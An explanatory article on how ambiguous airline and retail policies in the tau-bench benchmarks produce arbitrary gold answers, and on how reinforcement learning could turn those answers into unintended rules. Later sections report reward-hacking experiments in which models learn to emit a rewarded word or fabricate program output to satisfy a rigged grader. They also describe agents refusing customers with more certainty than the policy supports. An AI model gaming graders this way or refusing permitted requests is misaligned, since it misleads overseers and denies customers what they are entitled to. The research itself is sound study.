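# Unintended rules that AI agents learn from arbitrary answers to gray-zone training cases

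## How agents are trained to apply a company's policy

Customer-service agents are AI systems that answer a company's customers and act on their requests, for example by looking up an order, moving a booking or paying a refund. Each agent is built on a language model, a program that produces text one fragment at a time, and is connected to the company's software. The company that deploys the agent, called its operator, writes down what the agent may do for customers. The operator includes this text, the operator policy, in the instructions the model receives before every conversation. Like a call centre's handbook, the policy covers details such as baggage fees and when to transfer a customer to a human.

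A general-purpose language model makes mistakes when applying such a handbook, so developers train it for the job, mostly in simulated conversations where its mistakes don't affect real customers. Each training case pairs a customer's problem with a gold answer, the single outcome that the case's author marked as correct.

### One simulated case

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, launched a widely used collection of such cases, *τ-bench*, in June 2024. In one part, the agent works for a fictional airline. In the successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the airline's database holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has twelve tools, which are functions it can call by name. Six only read the database, such as one that returns the details of a reservation. The other six change it, such as `send_certificate`, which credits a customer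 with a travel voucher. The tools do not enforce all of the airline's rules. A cancellation that the policy forbids will go through if the agent calls the tool, so the agent has to apply the policy itself.

One clause of that policy covers delayed flights. In the 2024 wording, it applies to customers who are silver or gold members, have travel insurance or fly business class. If such a customer complains about a delay and wants to change or cancel the booking, the agent may offer a goodwill certificate worth $50 per passenger, but only after "confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". The agent must not offer compensation unless the customer complains and asks for it. Regular members flying economy or basic economy without insurance are not eligible.

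Suppose a silver member has booked economy seats for three people, the flight is late, and the customer wants to change flights and be compensated for the delay. The case writer puts these facts in a private instruction for a second language model, which plays the customer. The agent never sees this instruction, so it has to find out what the customer wants by talking to them. It asks for the customer's user ID and the reservation number, then uses the read tools to check the membership level, the number of passengers and the delay. Next it looks for another flight, lists the details of the change and waits for an explicit yes, which the policy requires before the agent alters a booking. It calls one write tool to change the flights and another to issue a $150 certificate. The customer model signals that the matter is settled, and the conversation ends.

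The grader then checks the agent's work against the gold answer, which the case's author has stored as a sequence of tool calls, in this example the change of flights and the $150 certificate. *SpeechGym* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the grader replays this sequence on a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the database the agent left behind. The check returns 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. A case can add further conditions, such as a confirmation number that must appear in the agent's replies. The grader multiplies the results, so one failed condition makes the whole score zero.

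Grading by the final state of the database is easy, and the results are hard to dispute. Thousands of differently worded conversations can end in the same correct booking, and a short program can score them all. However, the grade does not depend on what the agent told the customer. An agent that refuses a request but misquotes the policy gets the same grade as one that quotes it correctly when refusing, because both leave the database in the same state.

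For a request that the clause plainly decides, take the same delay and make the customer a regular member in economy with no insurance. The policy rules out compensation in so many words. The gold answer contains no certificate, and an agent that gives in to a persistent caller fails the case. (The silver member's $150 is very slightly looser, because the clause permits a gesture and does not promise one. Still, nothing in the text gives the agent a reason to withhold it.)

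### A request the clause does not decide

Now suppose the eligible customer is content to take the late flight. The customer wants compensation and no change to the booking at all.

τ²-bench contains this situation. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, an audit of the benchmark's policies, describes the case of Ethan Martin, who complains about a delayed flight on a booking for three and does not want to change or cancel it. On a strict reading Martin gets nothing: the clause makes the certificate available to people who want to change or cancel, and only after the agent has done so. On a lenient reading the clause describes the usual course of events. Most people who complain about a delay also want another flight, and "after" tells the agent in what order to do things. The 2024 text permits a certificate in one situation and contains no sentence forbidding it in the neighbouring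 one.

A case like this is a gray-zone case, meaning that two or more answers can be defended from the policy text. How much room the policy leaves here depends on the edition. Barres and colleagues' version adds a sentence at the end of the section: "Do not offer compensation for any other reason than the ones listed above." That makes refusal easier to defend in Martin's case, though one can still argue that a delay is among the listed reasons. Auditors also disagree. Cao considers both readings defensible, while Princeton's *Benchmark* page for a cleaned set of the original airline tasks lists certificates issued without their preconditions being met as answers that contradict the policy.

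The gold answer in Martin's case was based on the lenient view. It was a certificate for $150, with no change to the flights. In one run that Cao examined, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 took the strict view and concluded that it had to change the booking before it could pay. It changed the flights and then issued a certificate for exactly $150. The run scored zero because the changed flights meant that its database no longer matched the gold answer's.

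### Imitation and reward

Developers use two main methods to train an agent on such cases, often one after the other. One is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate finished conversations in which a person or a stronger model wrote the agent's side. The developer adjusts the model's internal numbers so that each of the agent's replies and tool calls becomes more probable given what came before. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) used 1,580 such conversations, and the model learned only from the agent's side because it does not have to produce the customer's words or the tools' output. The model learns to copy what the writer did, whatever the writer's reason. This can cause trouble, as in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), where "operator" means a human support worker. The researchers first trained an agent on adapted replies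 from support staff, who often knew things about the customer that the agent could not look up. The agent scored 55.2% on matching the right intent, well below the stronger model that served as its teacher, and the researchers switched to conversations that the teacher had generated. In Martin's case, a written conversation ends either with a certificate or without one, and the model becomes more likely to do the same.

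In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts the same case several times instead of copying a written conversation. The attempts differ because the model draws each fragment of text partly at random and the simulated customer varies too. The grader scores every attempt, and the training program adjusts the model to make the rewarded attempts more probable and the others less so. With Martin's gold answer as it stood, an attempt that issued the $150 and left the booking alone would become more probable, and a polite refusal less probable. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small models this way on τ²-bench's retail cases. A model with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) went from solving 46.7% of test cases to 53.9%, while one half that size did not improve. Results vary considerably between setups. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement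 Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) added smaller rewards for individual turns of the conversation and found that badly designed ones made the agent worse by up to 14 percentage points.

### Why every case needs a gold answer

A grader that checks the airline's final database against a correct version needs somebody to decide, for each case, what the records should look like at the end. This is also true of refusals, where the gold answer contains no write calls and every agent that pays fails. The score has only two values, so it can't show that the policy left the matter open.

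The designers of these benchmarks knew that this works only if the policy settles each case. τ-bench sets the rule that a customer's instructions should leave only one possible outcome under the policy, and Barres and colleagues likewise describe careful wording of those instructions as the way to secure a single path to a solution. The rule is sound, but it depends on the writer of each case noticing when a second outcome exists. A writer who reads the delay clause leniently, and never thinks of the strict reading, will write Martin's case in good faith and store a certificate as the correct answer.

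A gold answer is an arbitrary resolution when the policy allows it but does not support it over the alternatives. It reflects the habit or guess of whoever wrote the case. A wrong label is a gold answer that no reading of the policy allows, such as a certificate for the regular member in economy without insurance. Checking gold answers against the policy can reveal wrong labels but not arbitrary resolutions.

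### From test to training ground

τ-bench began as a test. In a test, a doubtful gold answer distorts a score: an agent with a defensible reading loses a point, and a table of results comes out slightly wrong. The agent itself stays as it was.

Developers now also train agents on the same cases. Fan and colleagues note that the public code of τ-bench and τ²-bench has an interface compatible with Gymnasium, a standard way of connecting a simulated environment to a reinforcement-learning program, even though their makers present both as test suites. τ²-bench also comes with an official division into training and test cases. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reports only 178 training cases across all three of the benchmark's industries. Since 20 of the 50 airline cases belong to the test part, about 30 remain to teach an agent the airline's policy, and a single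 compensation case would make up about a thirtieth of them. Some developers also build training data from the test cases. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) builds training conversations from all 50 of the original public airline tasks, the set in which Princeton's curators found the doubtful certificates.

Fan and colleagues trained a voice agent using τ²-bench's unchanged grader as the main source of reward, so training and the test defined success in the same way. The agent's success rate on a separately built voice benchmark rose from 24% to 53%. But when a grader supplies the reward, the agent is also trained to match the grader's gold answers, including the doubtful ones.

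Those answers can also change. In March 2026 Sierra released another version with many corrected cases, and the *τ³-Bench* announcement says the corrections resolved "incorrect expected actions and ambiguities". Cao compared the files and found that the gold answer no longer included Martin's certificate, although the text of the airline's policy was identical. An agent trained on the older file would be rewarded for giving Martin the certificate, while one trained on the newer file would be rewarded for refusing it.

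An agent trained on such cases may learn the case author's choice along with the policy and be unable to tell the two apart. It may then follow a rule that neither the operator nor the author intended, or refuse a customer with more certainty than the policy justifies. It may also carry the habit over to other operators' policies, which it never encountered in training.

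## Which cases a policy leaves undecided

Ethan Martin's request for compensation without a change of flight is one of a small number of τ²-bench cases that careful readers of the policy settle differently. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026), a set of test cases built on Amazon's return policy, calls a case ambiguous when the policy text could justify at least two final outcomes even if the agent knows every relevant fact. A gray-zone case is ambiguous in this sense. If the text could justify only one outcome, the policy decides the case, and any other gold answer is a wrong label. Two readings that end in the same booking do not create a gray zone, because the definition counts outcomes, not interpretations.

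### Errors, hard cases and unclear requests

Wrong labels are the easiest to recognise. Amazon researchers' audit of the original τ-bench, included in *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), found a retail case whose gold answer exchanged an item for itself. The shop's policy requires an exchange to be for a different option of the same product, so that answer is wrong on any reading of the policy.

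A question can also be hard but have only one right answer. To work out the amount of a delay certificate, an agent has to find the right booking, count its passengers and choose the right rate. In one of Cao's test runs, the model Mistral-Large-3 paid $200 to a customer travelling alone because it used the rate for cancelled flights and counted the passengers on a different booking. The policy sets $50 per passenger for a delay, so $200 was wrong whether or not the customer was entitled to a certificate.

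Sometimes the customer's request is unclear. For example, a customer with two cards on file asks to pay with "the credit card", and the gold answer accepts only one of them. Cuadron and colleagues judged that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions lacked this sort of detail. An agent can usually resolve such gaps by asking the customer. That doesn't help in a gray-zone case, because the agent needs to know what the operator intended.

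Lists of faulty cases tend to mix all of these. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known problems in the grading or description of 24 of the 50 airline cases. Its companion list, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, leaves out all 24, for reasons that range from type errors in the answer key to travel dates already in the past. The highest accuracy of any agent is 58.8% on the full set and 83.1% on the remaining 26 cases. Princeton does not count gray-zone cases separately, and much of the difference probably comes from plain mistakes.

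### Five kinds of gap

Cao calls a point in a policy a "loophole" if a competent agent could justify more than one course of action from the text. A gray-zone case is a customer's situation that falls into a loophole. One loophole can produce many gray-zone cases, or none if no customer runs into it. Cao sorts loopholes into five kinds.

| Kind of gap | Example from the airline's policy | What the text leaves open |
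|---|---|---|
| Scope gap: the policy does not cover the situation at all | An agent may not modify basic economy flights, but cancelling and booking are separate actions with their own rules | Whether the agent may cancel and rebook to get the result of a forbidden modification |
| Silence on an edge case: a clause covers the topic but omits a boundary | An eligible customer who complains about a delay and wants to change or cancel can get a certificate | What happens if the customer wants to keep the booking |
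| Conflicting clauses: two clear rules point in different directions | Travel insurance is one of four conditions for cancelling, but another passage treats it as a ground for a refund | Whether the conditions limit cancelling itself or only the refund |
| Implicit precondition: a rule relies on a term that the policy never defines | A customer can cancel a booking made "within the last 24 hrs" | From what moment the agent counts, and whether exactly 24 hours is enough |
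| Unclear combination: each rule is clear, but not whether an agent may apply them in sequence | Basic economy customers may change cabin but not flights; economy customers may change flights | Whether an upgraded ticket still counts as basic economy |

These categories overlap. For example, cancelling and rebooking also combines two actions that the policy treats separately, so it could fit equally well under unclear combinations.

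Cao's catalogue has only one entry for conflicting clauses, and Cao leaves it out of the total. The one case that involves this conflict has a gold answer that no reading allows. The conflict can still affect an agent's decisions. In a different case, OpenAI's GPT-5 took one side in one attempt, refusing to cancel the booking at all, and the other side in another, telling the customer that the conditions applied to cancelling for a refund.

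### An audit of 164 cases

Cao looked for gaps in two stages, beginning with the policy text alone. A language model helped find doubtful clauses, and Cao reviewed them using four tests. The scope test checks whether a clause covers the situation. The boundary test is for edge cases, such as a customer who declines an offer or a change that costs nothing. The composition test is for clauses that apply together, and the assumption test is for common-sense beliefs that a clause relies on but doesn't state.

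The delay clause passes the scope test because it plainly covers complaints about delays. It fails the boundary test because it does not mention a customer who wants to keep the booking. Arguably it also fails the assumption test, because its author seems to have assumed that people who complain about a delay want another flight.

In the second stage, Cao examined cases that agents had failed. A case counted as affected if the agent had relied on a particular clause, the clause was unclear or did not address the point, and a competent human employee could have defended the same decision. Cao excluded cases with wrong labels and failures caused by a simulated customer straying from its instructions or by a clear procedural error by the agent.

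GPT-5, Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 each attempted all 50 airline cases and all 114 retail cases four times, for a total of 1,968 runs. Cao found 17 gaps in the two policies, 15 of them in the airline's. Five of the airline gaps also appeared in failed runs, and together they affect seven cases. The table gives the number of successful attempts out of four.

| Airline case | Disputed question | GPT-5 | Kimi | Mistral |
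|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 2 | A certificate without a change of booking | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Task 27 | A certificate without a change of booking | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Task 5 | Compensation for a business-class customer who has not clearly asked for a change | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Task 13 | Cancelling and rebooking | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Task 29 | Cancelling and rebooking | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Task 32 | Upgrading first, then changing flights | 1 | 0 | 0 |
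| Task 45 | Upgrading first, then changing flights | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| All seven, out of 28 | | 9 | 12 | 10 |

The agents succeeded in 37% of attempts at these cases and 51% of attempts at the other 43. Each model's results also varied more across repeated attempts at these cases. Cao measured this as the variance of the four results, each scored 0 or 1. The variance is 0 when all four agree and 0.25 when they split evenly, and it averaged 0.110 on the affected cases and 0.068 on the others.

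Most of the drop in success comes from GPT-5, which fell from 64.5% to 32.1%. Kimi and Mistral each lost about five points, which is one or two of 28 attempts. Cao takes GPT-5's loss as a sign of ambiguity, arguing that the strongest model should have the least trouble with cases that are merely difficult. This is a fair argument against difficulty, but it does not rule out wrong labels. Twelve of GPT-5's 19 failures come from Tasks 2, 27 and 29, where it never matched the gold answer, and a strong model would also fail consistently if the gold answer were wrong.

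Many of the other failures were unrelated to the disputed clauses. Seven of Kimi's eight attempts at the certificate cases ended early because of tool errors or missing data. In three of the six failed runs of Task 45, Mistral stated a restriction correctly and then violated it. The 37% figure is therefore a poor measure of how often agents and case writers read a clause differently, and transcripts of individual runs are better evidence.

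The retail policy has two gaps, neither of which affected a case. An agent may call the tools for exchanging or modifying items only "once per order", but it is unclear whether a failed attempt counts. It is also unclear whether a customer can cancel or return an order after modifying it. In practice the shop's software settles both questions, because a modification moves the order out of "pending" status and the tools then reject further changes. The airline's software leaves much more for the agent to decide. According to the airline's policy, the tools do not check whether a customer qualifies for cancellation or compensation.

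Cao suggests that gaps do harm when a policy is too complicated for its operator to build into the tools. The airline's policy is both more complicated and less well enforced than the shop's, so comparing them can't show whether complexity or weaker enforcement matters. Both policies come from one benchmark, and Cao, the study's only author, decided which readings were defensible, though with written criteria. The seven cases are a minimum for this airline policy, because ten of its 15 gaps had no case that clearly tested them.

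### A real company's return policy

The airline is fictional, and its policy was written for a benchmark. Borkakoty and colleagues instead started from Amazon's published return policy. One sentence allows returns of items in "unused condition", which leaves unclear whether, for example, shoes worn around the house for an hour count as used.

A language model proposed ambiguous passages, and two human experts checked them. A second model then wrote 500 return requests that each depended on at least one such passage. The researchers kept 40 of these and combined each with ten simulated customers with different personalities to make 400 scenarios, none of which has a gold answer. Each conversation can end in seven ways, including a full refund, a partial refund, a replacement, a refusal and a handover to a human employee.

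For ten of the requests, two people marked which outcomes they considered plausible, without seeing any model's answer, and they disagreed substantially. This is the most direct evidence that the difficulty lies in the policy and not just in the models, although the sample is small. They disagreed about which outcomes were defensible, not just which was best, so the edge of the gray zone is also uncertain.

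Four models then handled every scenario: GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from Alibaba. All four reached the same outcome in 4.2% of scenarios, and they reached four different outcomes in 13.3%. The researchers also ran each model three times on a sample of the scenarios. Pairs of runs matched in 28.6% of comparisons for gpt-oss-120b and 69.5% for GPT-4.1, with the other two models in between.

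Borkakoty and colleagues conclude that models agree with themselves more than with each other, and that each interprets the policy in its own way. But the percentages are not directly comparable, because four answers are less likely to all match than two. A model that picked evenly at random among three outcomes would give matching answers in a third of pairs, but in only 1 in 27 sets of four (3.7%). The comparison therefore proves little about gpt-oss-120b. GPT-4.1, however, is consistent enough that it seems to have fairly settled habits.

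Some factors that affected the outcomes had no basis in the policy. Under the same return rules, agents instructed to be direct refused most often and agents instructed to be very helpful refused least, in all four models. Extraverted and neurotic customers got slightly better results than agreeable ones. In a further test, the agents' score for adherence to the policy rose by 0.26 on a five-point scale when the researchers gave them a fixed rule for each ambiguity.

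Neither Cao nor Borkakoty and colleagues trained a model on disputed answers. Their results describe what answers in gray-zone cases are like and how already trained models handle such cases, but they don't show what an agent would learn from those answers.

### The two delay certificates

τ²-bench contains a second customer in Martin's position. Noah Muller (Task 2) complains about a delayed flight and wants compensation. Muller has gold-tier membership and travel insurance, either of which is enough for eligibility, so the only dispute is whether the airline can pay without changing or cancelling the booking. Like Martin's, Muller's gold answer in the release of June 2025 was a certificate, in this case for $50.

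GPT-5 refused Muller a certificate in all four attempts, explaining that a certificate required a change or cancellation. Mistral paid Muller twice, once the expected $50 and once the mistaken $200. No attempt at Martin's case succeeded. GPT-5 withheld the certificate in every run except the one that changed the flights first, and Mistral once paid $50, the amount for one passenger instead of three.

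The March 2026 release removed both Martin's and Muller's certificates but left the policy unchanged. The simulated customer in Muller's case is now told never to change or cancel the booking, and the grading notes for Martin's case now give the customer's unwillingness to change the booking as the reason for not paying. Cao takes the reversal as evidence that the clause is ambiguous, since a trained case writer would not have misread a clear one. Cuadron and colleagues found the same two certificates in the original benchmark and listed them as plain errors. Their summary of the policy allows a certificate "only after the reservation is changed or cancelled", but the clause does not contain the word "only". GPT-5 also added "only" when it explained its refusal to Muller.

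The benchmark's maintainers sided with the Amazon researchers and recorded both certificates under "Incorrect Action". Barres and colleagues, announcing the March release, credit many of its corrections to an audit at Amazon and to fixes that users sent in, several of them from Anthropic. The release changed 29 of the 50 airline cases, including all seven of Cao's. A random choice of 29 cases would include all seven with a probability of 1.6%, and Cao counts the overlap as independent support. The overlap does suggest that something was wrong with the seven cases. But auditors who thought the certificates were simple mistakes would also have changed them, so the overlap is no evidence of a second defensible reading in the two certificate cases. The support is better for Tasks 13, 29, 32 and 45, which the maintainers filed under "Policy Loophole Prevention".

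Whether Muller's $50 was an arbitrary resolution or a wrong label therefore depends on whether the lenient reading is defensible. The 2025 edition's extra sentence on compensation counts against that reading, but whoever wrote the two cases evidently read the clause leniently.

Cao says the new customer instructions avoid the dispute because both readings now lead the agent to refuse a certificate. But under the lenient reading, as Cao describes it, a certificate does not depend on any change to the booking, so a customer who firmly refuses to change it would still qualify. The maintainers in effect chose the strict reading without writing it into the policy.

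### Upgrading a ticket to change a flight

Ivan Rossi (Task 32) has a basic economy booking from Newark to Los Angeles by way of Miami, and wants a nonstop flight on the same day. One clause forbids changes to basic economy flights. Another lets all reservations, including basic economy, "change cabin without changing the flights". An agent could therefore upgrade the tickets to economy and then change the flights under the economy rules, but the policy does not specify whether the upgraded tickets still count as basic economy. It is also unclear whether "without changing the flights" is a condition or just means that a customer can change cabin and keep the same flights.

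Rossi's gold answer uses the two-step route. In Task 45, a customer with a basic economy booking and a family emergency asks for a full refund, then for a flight on another date, and then to add insurance. The gold answer for that task refuses all three requests.

The models were no more consistent. GPT-5 and Mistral told Rossi that an upgrade would make the change possible, while Kimi held that the restriction still applied after an upgrade. Yet Kimi and GPT-5 each tried the upgrade once in the emergency case, and both runs scored zero. In Rossi's case, even agents that accepted the workaround mostly failed. Each model once made the upgrade and the flight change in a single call and got no credit, although Cao reports that the final booking was the same.

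The March 2026 release kept both outcomes but changed how the customers behave. Rossi now asks for the upgrade first, then separately for the new flight. The customer with the emergency now refuses to upgrade under any circumstances. Cao regards this pair as the strongest evidence that the policy is ambiguous, because the benchmark treats the workaround as correct in one case and incorrect in the other.

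But the two answers are compatible. To fix the policy, Cao proposes a sentence telling the agent not to suggest an upgrade as a workaround unless the customer explicitly requests it. This rule produces both gold answers. A policy that allowed the workaround freely would also produce them, since an agent cannot use it for a customer who refuses to upgrade.

An "only on request" rule fits the cases from June 2025 less well. Rossi was willing to upgrade on learning that the tickets were basic economy, but did not ask to, so the rule would have blocked the upgrade that the gold answer required. A looser rule that required only the customer's willingness would have allowed it. The other customer's instructions did not yet rule out an upgrade, so refusing that customer would need some further reason.

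Gold answers that seem to contradict each other may therefore follow a rule that the case writers never put into words. Even if the writers applied that rule consistently, the answers are still arbitrary in the sense that the policy's text does not support them, and the operator might reject the rule. Two cases are also too few to show which rule the writers followed. Rossi and the customer with the emergency differ in more than their attitude to upgrades, and a rule that denied the workaround to anyone who also asked for a refund would produce the same two answers.

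## How an arbitrary answer becomes a learned rule

An agent trained on Rossi's case and the emergency case would have only the conversations and their scores to learn from, not the writers' reasons. For such training to leave it with a rule that nobody intended, five things must be true:

1. The policy leaves the case open.
2. Training still marks one answer as correct.
3. That answer goes together with some feature of the case, such as the customer's tone or destination.
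4. Training gives the case at least as much weight as a clear one.
5. The model learns the feature, instead of memorising the individual case or ignoring it.

In Cao's audit, at most seven of the 50 airline cases were open, and none of the retail cases were. Part of the difference comes from the software, as Cao counted 32 checks that validate requests in the retail tools and 18 in the airline tools. If an operator's tools reject every doubtful request, a gap in the policy text gives the agent little to learn from.

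τ²-bench marks one answer as correct even in these cases. A developer could store several acceptable outcomes instead, and Cao recommends this for evaluation wherever a policy is underspecified.

### Coincidence and habit

An arbitrary answer can correlate with a feature of the case by chance. In an example with invented numbers, a writer has six cases in which an eligible customer wants a delay certificate but no change of booking, and flips a coin to choose each gold answer. The conversations differ in 200 yes-or-no features, such as whether the customer is a gold member, whether the flight leaves before noon and whether the first message contains a question mark. Each feature is present in half of all conversations and is independent of the coin flips and the other features.

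In any one case, a feature matches the coin flip with probability 1/2, so the probability that it is present in every paid case and absent from every refused one is (1/2)⁶, or 1/64. The reverse pattern is equally likely and separates the answers just as well, so each feature has a 1/32 chance of separating them perfectly. Although the writer had no rule, 200 features will therefore yield about six rules that fit the data (6.25 on average), and the chance of at least one is 99.8%.

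With twenty cases, the probability that a single feature separates the answers drops to 1 in 524,288, and the chance that any of the 200 does is about 1 in 2,600. But imperfect patterns are more likely to remain. About two of the 200 features would still agree or disagree with at least 16 of the 20 answers, and a model can learn a rule that has exceptions.

Real conversations have far more than 200 features, and many of them overlap. Overlap doesn't change the average number of perfect matches, but it makes them occur in clusters. A model will also learn some features much more easily than others. But there are often fewer than six cases. In Cao's audit, no disputed question affected more than two of the airline cases. Rossi and the customer with the emergency had opposite gold answers, and any two customers differ in about half of such features, so roughly 100 of the 200 would distinguish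 them.

Clear cases rule out some of these patterns. An agent that learned to pay every gold member who complained would soon fail a case in which a gold member asks for something the policy forbids. But clear cases don't test a pattern that applies only inside the gap. Among customers who keep their booking, an agent could pay those travelling before noon and refuse the rest without losing points on any clear case.

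Suppose the writer decides by habit instead of by coin. They feel sorry for people who have missed a family event, and grant them the certificate without thinking about the clause. With six cases, about six accidental patterns fit the answers as well as this real one. With twenty, the real pattern is probably the only one that still fits every answer, and it will still fit with 2,000. Collecting more cases removes coincidences but gives a model better evidence of the habit.

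Arbitrary answers, which have no support in the policy, can be random or systematic. Random answers have no connection with the rest of the case, so any pattern in them is a coincidence that comes from having few examples. Systematic answers follow the habits of whoever wrote them. If several writers have different habits, those habits partly cancel out. A language model that writes thousands of gold answers is in effect one writer, so its habits don't cancel out. The return-policy experiments suggest that some models, such as GPT-4.1, have fairly settled habits in gray-zone cases.

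### How much weight a disputed case gets

How much a case affects what a model learns depends on the training method. Many of the experiments described below use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model, introduced it. Older methods trained a second model to estimate how well an attempt should do. GRPO instead compares attempts at the same problem with one another, which uses less computing power.

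The agent makes n attempts, and the grader gives each a reward r. The training program calculates each attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. It assigns that advantage to every token in the attempt. A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

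With rewards of 0 and 1, suppose a share p of the attempts succeeds. The average reward is then p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which gives:

- advantage of a success: (1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p)
- advantage of a failure: (0 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = −√(p/(1 − p))

There are np successes and n(1 − p) failures. The absolute advantages of the successes add up to np × √((1 − p)/p) = n√(p(1 − p)), and those of the failures add up to the same amount, so the total for the case is 2n√(p(1 − p)). Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove this result in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* and use the total to measure how much a problem contributes to training. The values for eight attempts are as follows.

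| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Total, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 5.29 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 6.93 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 8.00 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 6.93 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 5.29 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

The total weight is greatest when the agent succeeds on half its attempts (p = 0.5). Such a case has a weight of 8, about one and a half times the 5.29 of a case that the agent solves seven times out of eight (p = 0.875). When all attempts succeed or all fail, no attempt differs from the average, so the case has no effect.

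The agent therefore learns nothing from a gray-zone case it never "solves". GPT-5 never matched the gold answer for Martin or Muller, so if Cao's runs had been training groups, the certificates would not have changed the model. The emergency case, where GPT-5 matched the gold answer in two of four runs, would have carried the greatest possible weight.

A single lucky success changes this. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that one success among 16 attempts has an advantage of √15, or about 3.87, compared with 1 for each success in an evenly split group. The agent gets the same reward even if it reached the right result for a bad reason. One stray certificate in 16 attempts at Martin's case would be strongly reinforced, although the group's total weight would be about half that of an evenly split group.

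Gray-zone cases carry more weight than clear ones only if agents are more often split on them. The average variance that Cao measured across repeated runs is a rough check, because the variance of a set of 0-or-1 results is p(1 − p). *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows mathematically that with large groups, a problem's effect is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p) in GRPO, and to p(1 − p) itself in Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division by the standard deviation. Under Dr. GRPO, the affected cases would therefore have carried about 1.6 times the weight of the others. But the average variance covers only seven cases, and some of the failures had nothing to do with the disputed clauses. A clear case can also be difficult, and it then gets as much weight as a gray one with the same success rate.

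*Harder Is Better* (2026) derives a similar bias towards problems of moderate difficulty and proposes a different divisor that gives every problem the same total. Some developers also filter their cases before training. For their experiments in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Rahman, Shen and colleagues kept only problems that the model solved at least once and at most 15 times in 16 attempts. In customer service, a filter like this would drop the clear cases that an agent always gets right and keep the gray ones that it answers inconsistently.

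Clear cases lose weight during training as the agent masters them. If the gold answers in a gap follow no pattern the agent has found, its success rate there stays near one half. Those cases then keep close to their full weight until the agent either finds a feature that predicts the answers or memorises them one by one.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the agent to imitate the written conversation whether or not it would ever have produced it, and *DeepSeekMath* lists the weight of every example as 1. The adjustment is larger when the agent was less likely to make the written choice. If the agent gives Martin's certificate a probability of q, the push towards it is proportional to 1 − q. The certificate therefore has close to the greatest possible effect on an agent that always refuses, although it has no effect on that agent in reinforcement learning.

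### Whether the model learns a rule

Suppose training pushes the agent towards giving Martin a certificate. The agent could associate the certificate with Martin's name or reservation number, which would affect no other customer. It could instead learn that customers who keep their booking get a certificate, or that groups of three do. The push could also be too weak to have a lasting effect.

With so few cases, a model may memorise the answers. Rahman and colleagues trained models from two families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, on as few as eight mathematics problems. The Llama model with three billion parameters came close to its highest training reward after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points on MATH-500, a standard test. A Qwen model half that size, with extra mathematical pretraining, kept improving for about 300 steps and gained 29.7 points. The researchers conclude that Llama mostly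 memorised answers, partly because its written reasoning often did not support them. Qwen's result is more worrying for an operator, because eight cases were enough to change how the model handled hundreds of problems it had not trained on.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that a faulty reward can teach a general behaviour, in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and rigged the grader to accept any answer that contained a certain word, even if the answer was wrong. When the word was "Certainly", the models opened with it and otherwise mostly reasoned correctly. When it was "python", they wrote a small program and then made up its output. The reward depended on one word, but the models learned the whole style of answer in which that word normally occurs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026),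 a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, reports that final accuracy was 0.6% with "python" and 64.3% with "Certainly", compared with 85.6% under a correct grader.

Egashira and colleagues repeated this with many three-token sequences and found that the outcome depended on how often the model produced the sequence before training and whether answers containing it tended to be right. Rare sequences that tended to appear in wrong answers faded because the correct part of the reward worked against them, but rare sequences could still spread if they tended to appear in right answers. The correct part of the reward doesn't work against a rule that applies only within a gap in the policy, so by this logic such a rule should be among the patterns that persist.

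The comparison is imperfect because a model can write "python" in any response, but an agent can't turn a customer into a gold member. The agent does control its own decision, though. If the gold answers in a gap mostly go one way, then refusing (or paying) is rewarded as the word "python" was, and the agent can do it with every customer.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied models whose programs were graded by faulty tests during training. The wrong programs that earned rewards were of kinds the untrained models already wrote, and their share did not grow after the first training steps. Zhang takes this as a sign that training selected existing mistakes rather than teaching new ones. If the same holds for gray-zone cases, an arbitrary gold answer would mainly strengthen a reading of the clause that the agent already sometimes favored. This is consistent with GRPO,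 which can only reward answers that the agent produces during training.

### The evidence that models tolerate wrong labels

The main objection to this argument is that training sets have always contained mistakes and models learn despite them. If a model can learn without correct labels on a third of its problems, a few debatable certificates shouldn't matter.

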